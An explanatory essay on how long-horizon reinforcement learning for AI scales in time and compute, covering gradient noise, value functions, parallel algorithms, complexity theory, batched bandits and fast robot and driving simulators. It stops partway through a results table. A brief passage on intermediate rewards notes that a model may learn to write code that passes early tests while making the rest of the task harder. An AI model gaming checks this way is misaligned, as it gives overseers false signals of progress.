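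In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. At twice the slope, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. These experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so the gain may not hold at that scale. Khatri and colleagues also raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, and the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling.

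Fixing mistakes may have helped as much as new ideas. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, an answer to Patel's question, the software engineer Sean Goedecke repeats a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 run added up many small values in a 16-bit number format, which gives wrong results when the sum is large. Fixing a few bugs like that could save more than the extra compute that longer episodes need. Outsiders don't know how much labs have gained this way.

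### Skills that carry over

Models may also get better at long tasks by practising short ones. Suppose a task has n steps, and on each step the model makes a fatal mistake with probability e. It completes the task with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 0.69/e steps. That is 69 steps for a model that fails on one step in 100, and 693 for one that fails on one in 1,000. If training on short tasks cuts the model's error rate to a tenth, its horizon grows about tenfold without any training on longer tasks.

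This fits METR's original paper, which attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Goedecke adds persistence as another cause. In an Apple experiment, models refused to work through puzzles with hundreds of moves, although they could carry out any shorter stretch of the same moves. Persistence might carry over from one kind of task to another, but Goedecke guesses that models acquired it by training on longer and longer episodes.

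Random mistakes don't explain every failure, either. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If its failures came only from random mistakes, made at the same rate on every task, it would have succeeded on roughly half its attempts at nearly every task. It presumably lacked some skill needed for the third it always failed, and short tasks can teach that skill only if they require it.

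Some skills may be needed only in long tasks. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### How many episodes a longer task needs

When a model does have to learn from long episodes, the number of episodes it needs also affects the cost. In GRPO and similar methods, each episode contributes

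g = Â × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

to the update, where Â is the episode's advantage and the sum runs over all its tokens. Each term points in the direction that would make one token more likely.

Suppose the reward depends on only one of T decisions. The other T − 1 decisions contribute terms to the gradient estimate that average to zero over many episodes but add noise. Because these terms are uncorrelated, their variances add, so the noise variance grows in proportion to T while the useful part of the gradient stays the same size. The trainer then needs T times as many episodes for an equally accurate gradient, and since each episode is also T times as long, the total number of tokens grows as T².

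*Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the leaders of the start-up General Reasoning, lists this growing variance among the main problems of training on long tasks. Most real tasks should be less extreme than the example, because many of the decisions made during them affect the result.

Wall-clock time grows less than compute, because the extra episodes can run in parallel and noisier gradients raise the critical batch size. In the example, training on a task ten times as long takes 100 times the compute but, with enough machines, only ten times the wall-clock time.

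A theorem gives some reason to hope that the number of episodes need not grow much as tasks get longer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, studied tabular problems, which have a limited number of states and actions. They scaled the rewards so that each episode's total lay between 0 and 1, because longer episodes could otherwise look harder just from having more reward at stake. Under this condition, they proved that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only logarithmically with the number of steps per episode. Other researchers had conjectured that it must grow much faster.

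This is possible partly because the same states recur, so a longer episode also provides more observations of what each action does. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, which hardly ever repeats. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, so a guarantee that depends on the number of states is useless here. The method in the proof is also far too slow for realistic problems, because it has to evaluate an enormous set of policies.

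Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the number of episodes, not their length, so a task ten times as long still takes at least ten times as much experience to learn.

### Feedback before the end

Intermediate rewards can shorten the wait for feedback. At 100 tokens per second, a model working on a million-token task with ten checkpoints gets its first reward after 17 minutes instead of 2.8 hours. Intermediate rewards also provide more information, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial score. A score given only at the end, such as the share of tests passed, does not shorten the wait. Rewarding checkpoints can also train the wrong behavior, such as writing code that passes early tests but makes the rest of the task harder.

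Where nothing can serve as a checkpoint, a critic, also called a value function, can provide a substitute. If V(sₜ) is its prediction of the final reward at step t, the trainer can use the change after n more steps,

V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ),

as an estimate of how much those steps helped. A chess player who wins the opponent's queen does not have to wait for checkmate to know that the move was good.

Taylor and Taylor propose using a value function for tasks so long that asynchronous training no longer helps. In their experience, training normally tolerates a lag of up to eight updates. If an episode takes weeks, the trainer would soon reach that limit and have to wait. With a value function, it could keep updating before the episode ends. They present no measurements of how well this works, and they acknowledge that errors in the value function's predictions would bias the training.

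Such errors can build up over a long task. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park explains how this happens in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible action. It trains each estimate to match the reward for the next step plus the estimate for the step after that. If each estimate adds the same small bias, the total over 1,000 steps can be 1,000 times as large. Using the rewards for the next ten steps plus the estimate that follows them reduces the number of estimates in the sequence to 100.

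Park and colleagues tested four standard methods on simulated robots and puzzles that required over 1,000 steps. Even with up to a billion recorded steps of training data, about 1,000 times the usual amount, none of the methods solved all the tasks. Larger models and longer training did not fix this. Looking several steps ahead helped considerably, and splitting the task into a hierarchy of shorter ones worked even better. Park cautions that most such techniques reduce the problem only by a constant factor, so it returns when tasks get longer.

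These experiments used fixed recordings, not language models. Park also notes that the methods common for language models accumulate much less bias because they rely less on such chains, though their gradients are noisier. A value function with a 100,000-token lookahead would need only ten links for a million-token episode, so the bias might stay manageable.

The value function still has to learn from finished episodes. A lab can collect thousands of finished programming episodes in a few days, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. If the result takes six months, a 90-day run ends before the model receives any reward based on the actual results of its own choices. Until those results arrive, the value function has to rely on records of past projects, and it may badly misjudge a strategy that nobody has tried.

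## What theory says must happen in sequence

People often compute steps in order just because that is the obvious way. Whether they have to depends on two separate questions. The first is whether a computer can finish a known sequence of steps faster by working on many of them at once. The second is how many times a learner must try things, see the results and adjust, even if it can try any number of things each time.

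### A thousand steps in ten rounds

Take a savings account whose balance after month t is

xₜ = aₜxₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ is that month's interest factor and bₜ the deposit. Suppose the bank has fixed all the factors and deposits in advance. Going month by month, 1,024 months take 1,024 steps. But two months in a row follow a rule of the same form as one:

xₜ₊₁ = (aₜ₊₁aₜ)xₜ₋₁ + (aₜ₊₁bₜ + bₜ₊₁).

A computer can work out both brackets without knowing any balance. In the first round, it combines each month's rule with the previous month's, which gives rules that span two months. In the second round, it combines each of these with the rule that ends two months earlier, which gives rules that span four months. After ten rounds, each month has a rule that reaches back to the opening balance, and one more multiplication and addition per month gives all 1,024 balances at once.

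This procedure, called a parallel prefix scan, needs 9,217 combinations instead of 1,024 ordinary steps, although a variant with about 20 rounds needs only about 2,000 combinations.

The scan works because a combined rule is no longer than the rules that went into it. Most nonlinear rules get longer when combined. For example, squaring a number and adding one gives a formula of degree 2, doing it twice gives degree 4, and doing it 1,024 times gives degree 2¹⁰²⁴.

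### Guessing the whole path and correcting it

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. In general its rule is nonlinear, sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), so a scan cannot be applied directly. Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, got round this with a method called DEER. It starts with a guess for every state on the path, for instance all zeros. Then it replaces each curved rule by its tangent at the guessed state:

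new sₜ = fₜ(old sₜ₋₁) + Jₜ × (new sₜ₋₁ − old sₜ₋₁),

where Jₜ is the derivative of fₜ. This is a linear rule like that of the savings account, so a scan can solve it for the whole path. The result becomes the next guess, and the program repeats the correction until the path stops changing. It is Newton's method, the classic way to solve an equation by following tangents, with the entire path as the unknown. Each correction takes a number of rounds proportional to log T for a path of T steps, as *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025) sets out.

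The starting state is known, so the first correction makes s₁ exact, the second makes s₂ exact, and so on. At worst the method needs T corrections, which is slower than taking the steps in order. But once a guess is close, each correction roughly squares the error, from 0.01 to 0.0001 to 0.00000001.

For a million-step sequence whose state was a single number, Lim and colleagues cut the time from 8.7 seconds to 15 milliseconds on one GPU. The speedup was largest for long sequences and small states. If the state has D numbers, Jₜ is a table with D² entries, and combining two tables takes about D³ multiplications. Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs*, therefore developed quasi-DEER, which keeps only the table's diagonal. They also developed a version that is more stable because it limits how far each correction can move the path.

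*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) compares training times on a classification task with 17,984 steps per sequence. A full training run took 11 hours with DEER and 4 hours with quasi-DEER, two parallel methods that reached similar accuracy. Step-by-step training had not finished after 24 hours.

These gains require spare hardware. Every correction recomputes all the steps, so a path that needs ten corrections takes at least ten times the computation. Once the GPU is full, the time again grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. A lab that already fills its machines with parallel episodes would finish each episode sooner but complete fewer of them in the same period.

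Training updates also form such a sequence, with the model's parameters as the state. In principle, a lab could guess the parameters after each of the next 1,000 updates and correct all the guesses together. For a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, the guesses alone would fill 140 terabytes, and each round of corrections would need gradients at 1,000 different parameter settings. This method would save time only if it needed far fewer than 1,000 rounds.

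### Stable and chaotic systems

The number of corrections depends on how predictable the system is. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, measure this by the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small disturbance δ grows or shrinks over t steps to about

δ × e^(λt).

If λ is 0.1, the system is chaotic, and a disturbance of one part in a trillion grows to full size in 276 steps. If λ is −0.1, the system is predictable, and a full-size disturbance fades to one part in a trillion in the same number of steps. Gonzalez and colleagues proved that a parallel computer can find the path of a predictable system over T steps in time proportional to (log T)² at worst. For a million steps, (log₂ T)² is about 400.

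A simpler method, which uses no derivatives and recomputes every state from the old guess for the state before it, shows why predictability matters. If the rule halves any difference between two states, the largest error on the path halves in every round, so thirty rounds reduce it about a billionfold, whether the path has a thousand steps or a million. If the rule doubles differences, an error doubles with each step along the path, and the method guarantees only one more correct state per round. Tangents help, but in a chaotic system they are accurate only for guesses extremely close to the true path.

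In a simulated environment, λ depends on the policy as well as the physics. Suppose a pole's tilt grows by 10% per step without intervention, so that xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ and λ is about 0.1. A policy that pushes back by 0.3xₜ changes the rule to xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ, and λ falls to about −0.2. The same simulator can therefore be hard to parallelise over time at the start of training, when the policy is poor, and become easy to parallelise once the policy is competent.

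Randomness doesn't prevent these methods from working, because the program can draw all the random numbers beforehand. Abrupt changes are a greater problem, because a tiny shift can decide whether two objects collide, and the derivative doesn't reflect this. An agent at a computer terminal is even harder to handle, since one different character in a command can change everything that follows. The methods could therefore shorten simulations of smooth, stable physics, but they offer little for programming or other work with text.

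### Problems that may resist every parallel method

Failing to find a fast parallel method does not prove that none exists. Complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size n, has two classes that help to state the question:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.
- NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of n.

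A problem in NC can be solved with moderate work and very small serial depth. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. Most researchers believe that P is larger.

Among problems in P, the P-complete ones are the most likely to lie outside NC. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel program can translate every other problem in P into it. The standard example is working out the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. A computer can evaluate the gates in order, but nobody knows a parallel method that is fast on every deep circuit. Such a method would give every other problem in P a fast parallel solution, so NC would equal P.

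Researchers often call P-complete problems "inherently sequential". If NC and P differ, this means that no parallel method can solve all cases in time bounded by a power of log n. It doesn't rule out large speedups. A method that needed √n rounds would solve a million-step problem in 1,000 rounds, which is a thousand times faster, but it would not put the problem in NC. A method that does put a problem in NC can also be of little practical use, since one that takes (log₂ n)⁵ rounds needs about 3 million rounds when n is a million.

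Whether NC equals P was apparently still an open question in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled many old questions in the field that year. Proving the classes different would require showing that some problem in P has no fast parallel method. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

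Known lower limits on circuit size and depth are still very weak. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI paper from the same month proves that a circuit for finding duplicates in a list needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a. Earlier limits for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. Even the new limit implies a minimum depth only slightly more than log n, while separating NC from P requires proving a minimum depth greater than every fixed power of log n.

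Some problems that seemed to need sequential work have turned out not to. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair up two groups, such as workers and jobs, when only certain pairs are allowed. Five researchers showed in June 2026 that this problem is in NC, which had been open since the 1980s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*

A family of algebraic computations also parallelises well. Fortnow notes that if a moderate-sized circuit uses addition and multiplication to compute a polynomial of moderate degree, an equivalent circuit exists with a depth of about (log n)². The limit on degree excludes long nonlinear chains, such as squaring a number 1,000 times in a row.

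### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. They propose that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning, are inherently serial, so that progress on them requires longer chains of computation as well as more parallel work.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of one pass barely grows with the size of the problem. If NC and P differ, one pass cannot solve every case of a P-complete problem, however wide the layers are. Writing out the reasoning adds another pass for every token. On this view, a model that skips intermediate steps to save time loses the ability to solve some problems, and widening its layers cannot restore that ability.

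Liu and colleagues also prove that repeated passes do not enable a well-trained diffusion model to solve inherently serial problems when its output size is fixed. The result may not hold if the output grows with the problem, as it can in a diffusion language model, but they see little evidence so far that such models benefit strongly from more serial steps.

Their conclusions assume that some problems in P have no fast parallel solution, which is unproven, though few theorists doubt it. A more serious objection is that the theorems concern the hardest cases of a problem, while ordinary cases may be much easier to parallelise, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

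A problem that needs many steps in sequence in the worst case can still be fast to solve in parallel in other cases. Suppose a warehouse's stock each day depends in some complicated way on its stock the day before. In the worst case, finding the stock after 1,000 days takes 1,000 steps in sequence. But if a lorry refills the warehouse completely on one day in ten, chosen at random, the stock depends only on what has happened since the last refill. A computer can then start from all the refills at once, and it needs only as many steps as the longest gap between them, typically around 50. Similarly, physical simulation may be serial in general, but Gonzalez and colleagues showed that stable systems can be simulated quickly in parallel.

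Experiments would have to show how serial real tasks are. Liu and colleagues suggest using such tasks to test models that have different mixes of serial and parallel computation. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) takes up the hypothesis with a recurrent model trained on data that include step-by-step code improvements and bug fixes. Today's chips run such a model inefficiently because it performs many small operations in a row and spends much of its time waiting for memory. Better software can reduce the overhead, but training time still grows with the length of the sequence.

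### Choosing between known options takes few rounds

The results so far concern computations whose rules are known. A learner also has to find out how the world responds, and theorists measure this by counting rounds of feedback. In each round, the learner can make many trials at once but sees their outcomes only when the round ends.

Suppose a hospital will give each of a million patients one of two drugs and doesn't know which is better. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The regret is the expected number of successful treatments lost compared with giving everyone the better drug.

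After n patients, the hospital can detect a difference in success rates of about 1/√n, leaving out constant factors. If the first batch has t₁ patients, it loses at most about t₁ successes. Any difference still hidden after that is at most about 1/√t₁, so a second batch that ends with patient t₂ loses at most about t₂/√t₁. The total is smallest when all batches risk about the same loss, R. This gives

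t₁ = R, t₂ = R^(3/2), t₃ = R^(7/4),

and so on. With M batches, the last one has to end at patient T, so

R = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

For a million patients, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| One patient at a time | 1,000 |

With four batches, the hospital would look at the results three times, after about 1,600, 63,000 and 400,000 patients, which is nearly as good as looking a million times.

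*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet et al., 2015) shows that with two options, about log log T batches are enough to achieve the best possible worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao et al., 2019) extends this result to any fixed number of options and also proves lower bounds for learners that fix the batch schedule in advance.

More batches help when one drug is clearly better. A hospital that adjusts after every patient then loses only about log T successes over T patients. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) credits earlier work with showing that about log T batches are enough to match this. For a million patients, that is roughly 14 to 20 batches.

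These results assume that the options are known at the start, that their success rates stay the same, and that treating one patient does not affect another. These assumptions roughly fit a lab comparing a few training recipes, but not an agent in the middle of a long task, because its earlier actions determine what it can try next.

### Long tasks can need many rounds

Suppose an agent must pass through a corridor with 100 locked doors. It has ten keys for each door, only one of which fits, and a wrong key ends the attempt. In one round, a million copies of the agent can try every combination of keys for the first six doors, since 10⁶ is a million. At the end of the round, all the copies learn the right six keys. In the next round, they go through those doors and try every combination for the next six.

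| Attempts per round | Doors opened per round | Rounds for 100 doors | Rounds for 1,000 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 34 | 334 |
| 1 million | 6 | 17 | 167 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 12 | 112 |

Going from a million copies to a billion only reduces the number of rounds from 17 to 12, while a corridor ten times as long needs about ten times as many rounds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved general limits of this kind. They count deployments. In each deployment, the learner uses a policy to collect a large batch of episodes before revising it. Their theorems cover linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of each next state are linear functions of d known features of the current state and action. If the batch size is at most a fixed power of the problem's size, the worst-case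 number of deployments must grow in proportion to the number of steps per episode, H, up to a logarithmic factor. If every deployment uses a single policy with no randomness, this number grows as d × H, even with unlimited data. With such a policy, all million copies in the corridor would try the same key, and finding all 100 keys could take about 900 rounds.

This is consistent with Wang, Du and colleagues' theorem in the previous section, which says that the number of episodes grows only logarithmically with their length. The theorem assumes a fixed number of states, while each extra door adds a state.

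The rounds also get longer, because each attempt starts at the first door. At one minute per door, the 17 rounds for 100 doors take 916 minutes. The 167 rounds for 1,000 doors take about 84,000 minutes, or 92 times as long. The earlier estimate of ten times the wall-clock time for a task ten times as long assumed a fixed number of updates. If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the task's length, the time grows roughly as the square of that length.

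A simulator that can save its state avoids this, because each round can begin at the last open door. The two corridors then take 100 and 1,000 minutes. A laboratory or a company usually can't return to an earlier state.

The corridor is hard because the agent starts with no idea which key fits, but a pretrained model usually has some idea. If it picked the right key 90% of the time, it would get through all 100 doors with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Among a million attempts, about 27 would succeed in the first round, and one success reveals every key. If it were right half the time, the best of a million attempts would typically pass about 20 doors, so the corridor would take about five rounds. The lower bound therefore describes long tasks unlike the training data better than tasks that resemble it.

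### Many gradients at once

Training is also a search with feedback. A lab might hope to need fewer rounds by computing gradients at millions of parameter settings at once, instead of only at the latest one.

Theorists have studied how many steps must happen in sequence when minimizing convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Besides convexity, the algorithm is given only a limit on the function's steepness. In each round it chooses a set of points and receives the function's exact value and gradient at all of them. The number of points per round can be at most a fixed power of d, the number of variables. If the search region has radius 1 and the slope is never more than 1, ordinary gradient descent gets within ε of the minimum value after about 1/ε² rounds, using one gradient per round.

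Nemirovski proved in 1994 that parallel queries cannot remove the need for many rounds. The result covers functions with kinks, a search region shaped like a cube, and methods that use no randomness. Diakonikolas and Guzmán, in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), give the bound for K queries per round as

rounds ≥ constant × (d / ln(dK))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε).

With a million variables, a billion queries per round and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 140 rounds, leaving out the constant. With a trillion queries per round, it is still about 130.

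Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a similar result for a round search region and for methods that use randomness. They showed that parallel queries do not improve on the best methods that make one query per round until the number of rounds reaches about d^(1/3), where d is the number of variables. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised this threshold to about √d. For a million variables, that is an increase from about 100 rounds to about 1,000.

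The proofs use functions with a hidden sequence of directions. Each round reveals the next direction, but the learner can make progress along it only in the following round. Guessing ahead fails because there are so many possible directions. With a million variables, a random guess typically has an overlap of about 0.001 with the hidden direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of a billion guesses reaches only about 0.006.

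Past the threshold, parallel gradients help. Bubeck and colleagues' method takes about d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. For a million variables and ε = 0.001, that is about 10,000 rounds, while gradient descent takes a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the square root of that is about 1.3 million. Its estimated 350,000 updates are well below this. In that range, the theory does not guarantee that computing gradients in parallel helps in the worst case. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed by reducing noise, but the theory already assumes exact gradients. Its limits therefore apply to S_min, the number of updates that would remain with perfect gradients.

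Real networks may still need far fewer rounds than the worst case. Their loss is not convex, which could make the search harder, but nobody designed it to hide the next useful direction. Diakonikolas and Guzmán's bounds also cover smoother functions, but only when the number of variables is large relative to the required accuracy. In a real network, the number of directions that matter may be much smaller than the number of parameters. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, 768 of about 85 million directions accounted for much of the need for frequent updates. The square root of 85 million is about 9,200, and the square root of 768 is about 28.

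## Simulators that run faster than real time

Programs that play games or control robots do most of their learning in simulators, which can produce experience much faster than the real world. The experience rate, the simulated time that all copies live together per unit of wall-clock time, is a product:

experience rate = speed of one copy × number of copies.

A thousand copies of a simulator running at normal speed and one copy running at a thousand times normal speed both produce 1,000 days of experience in a day. But each of the thousand copies covers only one day, while the single fast copy covers nearly three years. Only in the fast copy could an AI see the result of a choice it made a year earlier.

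### OpenAI Five's slow games

OpenAI Five learned to play full five-a-side Dota 2, in which a game lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 180 days of training, spread over ten months because of restarts and reversions. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) puts the total experience at about 40,000 years. That is about 220 years of play per day of training, an experience rate of about 81,000 times real time.

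Each game ran at half of real-time speed. This let the machines run slightly more than twice as many games at once as they could in real time, so total throughput rose a little. If a year of play means a year of game time, about 160,000 games must have been running at once on average. A 45-minute game took an hour and a half, so no more than about 2,900 games could be played one after another in 180 days.

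Some games took up to two hours, so OpenAI Five could have made only about 2,200 updates if each had waited for a complete game. Early in the project, the machines playing the games sent in only finished games. The data could be thousands of gradient steps old by the time the trainer used it, and the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final system, each machine sent in 34 seconds of play about once a minute, and the trainer used a critic's prediction in place of the rest of the game.

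### From processor clusters to one graphics chip

OpenAI Five's games ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), while its policy ran on graphics chips (GPUs) in other machines. At every step, the game sent its state to a GPU and waited for an action. Training for the robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube used a similar arrangement, with 64 GPUs and 920 machines of 32 CPU cores each. It generated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

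*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes two bottlenecks in training with CPU-based simulators. Moving data between a CPU and a GPU can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own computation. A CPU also typically runs one simulation per process, so the number of cores and the available memory limit how many simulations can run at once.

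One study used Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that runs the physics, rewards, policy and policy updates on the GPU. The GPU performs each operation for thousands of robots at once, and no data has to leave its memory between steps. Each simulation step took only slightly longer with more robots, so throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of robots, up to about 4,000.

Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. In each of 1,500 updates, 4,096 simulated robots each ran for 24 time steps, at 50 steps per simulated second. This produced 147 million steps, or 34 days of experience, in under 20 minutes on one GPU. Together the robots gathered experience at about 2,500 times real speed, but each one ran for only 12 simulated minutes, at about 0.6 times real speed. Earlier projects that taught robots to walk over difficult ground using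 terrain measurements needed 82 to 120 hours of training.

A fast simulator does not guarantee fast training. According to Emerge Lab's *pufferdrive 2.0*, the driving simulator GPUDrive was impressively fast on its own, but complete training ran at only about 50,000 steps per second, partly because of how the simulator arranged data in memory.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GigaFlow, a driving simulator designed around the whole training process. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds on eight A100 GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. One small network of six million parameters controls them all, so a single pass through it chooses actions for about 2.6 million drivers. The simulator also precomputes what drivers can see of the map and looks it up during the run.

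GigaFlow produces 42 years of driving per hour, which is 360,000 times real time. That total is spread across 2.6 million simulated drivers, so each one advances at only about 0.14 times real time, including the pauses for updates. A full run covers 9,500 years and 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, but the average driver drives for only about 32 hours.

The resulting policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any benchmark data. In GigaFlow's simulated traffic, it averaged three million kilometres between incidents. These results may be difficult to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt with another simulator, PufferDrive, but the policies trained there did not reach GigaFlow's performance.

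### The record so far

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned to play a team game in a 3D maze using images of 84 × 84 pixels. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents for two billion steps each. At 15 steps per second of game time, each agent gained about four years of experience. The games ran in 1,920 processes with four players each, so the run would have taken six days at normal speed. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans.

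DeepMind trained an early version of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips per agent. Each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, according to a DeepMind statement quoted by the technology site bit-tech. That is up to 5,200 times real time. Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, explained in an online Q&A that 200 years was the maximum for any agent and amounted to about ten million games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that a later version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

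By 2025, humanoid robots could learn to walk about as quickly as ANYmal had, although they are harder to control. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two models of humanoid robot on one consumer GPU, an RTX 4090. The simulated robots learned to stand and walk on rough ground while the simulator pushed them and varied their mass, friction and motor response.

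General Motors' driving simulator, Boxworld, represents traffic in a simplified, abstract form. In *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time*, Snyder (2026) reports that it simulates 1,000 kilometres of driving per second of GPU time. That rate matches the 50,000× in the title if both figures describe a single GPU and the cars average 72 kilometres per hour. GigaFlow's rate works out to 45,000 times real time per GPU, so Boxworld gathers experience only slightly faster, though Snyder does not name the chip it runs on.

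The table summarizes these systems. Most of the rates are calculated from experience and time, and a dash means there is no firm figure. The range for the Rubik's cube hand is based on reading "several months" as four to eight months.

| System | Hardware | Experience | Wall-clock time | Experience rate | Copies × speed of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 1,920 game processes | 127 years across 30 agents | – | – | up to 7,680 × – |
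| OpenAI Five | up to 1,536 GPUs for updates, plus machines for playing | 40,000 years | 180 days | 81,000 | 160,000 × 0.5 |
| AlphaStar, early version | 16 TPUs per agent | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | up to 5,200 per agent | – |
| Rubik's cube hand | 64 GPUs and 29,440 CPU cores | 13,000 years | several months | 20,000 to 40,000 | – |
| ANYmal walking | 1 GPU | 34 days | under 20 minutes | 2,500 | 4,096 × 0.6 |
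| GigaFlow driving | 8 GPUs | 9,500 years | under 10 days | 360,000 | 2.6 million × 0.14 |
| Humanoid walking | 1 GPU | – | 15 minutes | – | thousands × – |
| Boxworld driving | 1 GPU | – | – | 50,000 | – |

Every single-copy speed in the table is below real time. The rates also depend heavily on what the simulator computes. One GPU produced 45,000 days of driving per day in GigaFlow but only 2,500 days of walking in Isaac Gym, because simulating a car moving along a map takes much less computation than simulating a robot's legs hitting stairs. The GPUs differed too, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

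### More environments, less learning from each

With a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer steps per robot between updates. Rudin and colleagues write this as

B = n_robots × n_steps.

With a batch of 98,304 steps, 4,096 robots take 24 steps each, about half a second of simulated time. With 16,384 robots, each takes only six steps, or 0.12 seconds. Using more robots speeds up training, but beyond a certain number the final policy becomes much worse. A stumble may take longer than 0.12 seconds to turn into a fall, so the rewards in that time give little information about whether an action was good. Rudin and colleagues found that learning was worse when each robot took fewer than about 25 consecutive steps.

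Keeping the fragments long requires a larger batch. A run with 20,000 robots and 50 steps each, or a million steps per update, produced the best policy but took much longer. Using very few robots gave somewhat worse results, because consecutive steps from one robot are very similar. The best compromise for this task was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with batches of 100,000 to 200,000 steps.

Larger batches also have diminishing returns. In small-scale tests of early Dota training, Berner and colleagues found that making the batch eight times as large cut the number of updates needed to reach a given skill level by a factor of 2.5. McCandlish and colleagues' estimate of the critical batch size for Dota would suggest a gain much closer to eightfold, but the critical size is usually smaller early in training, and Berner and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each batch size. The speedup also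 seemed to grow as the agents became more skilled. Even a 2.5-fold gain was valuable, since a later run with the larger batch took two months instead of an estimated five.

Part of the waste comes from copies that all try nearly the same thing. *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024) studied robot arms and hands in 24,576 simulated environments, each contributing 16 steps per update. It started from PPO, which all the GPU-trained walking and driving systems above either used or were compared with. In robotics, PPO usually picks each action at random from a bell curve around the policy's preferred action. Most choices are therefore close to that action, and adding environments mainly adds near-duplicates.

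SAPG divides the environments among six policies. Five of them, the followers, learn only from their own attempts, and some versions give them bonuses of different sizes for acting more randomly. The sixth, the leader, learns from its own attempts and an equal number sampled from the followers. It applies importance weights to the followers' attempts. All six policies share most of their parameters, so they can share skills.

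The table shows the average number of successes per episode after 20 billion steps. Population-based training also uses six policies, but each learns separately, and the program regularly replaces the worst with modified copies of the best. Singla and colleagues report SAPG results for different settings, and the table shows the better one.

| Task | PPO | Population-based training | SAPG |
|---|---|---|---|
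| Grasp an object and hold it in place | 1.3 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
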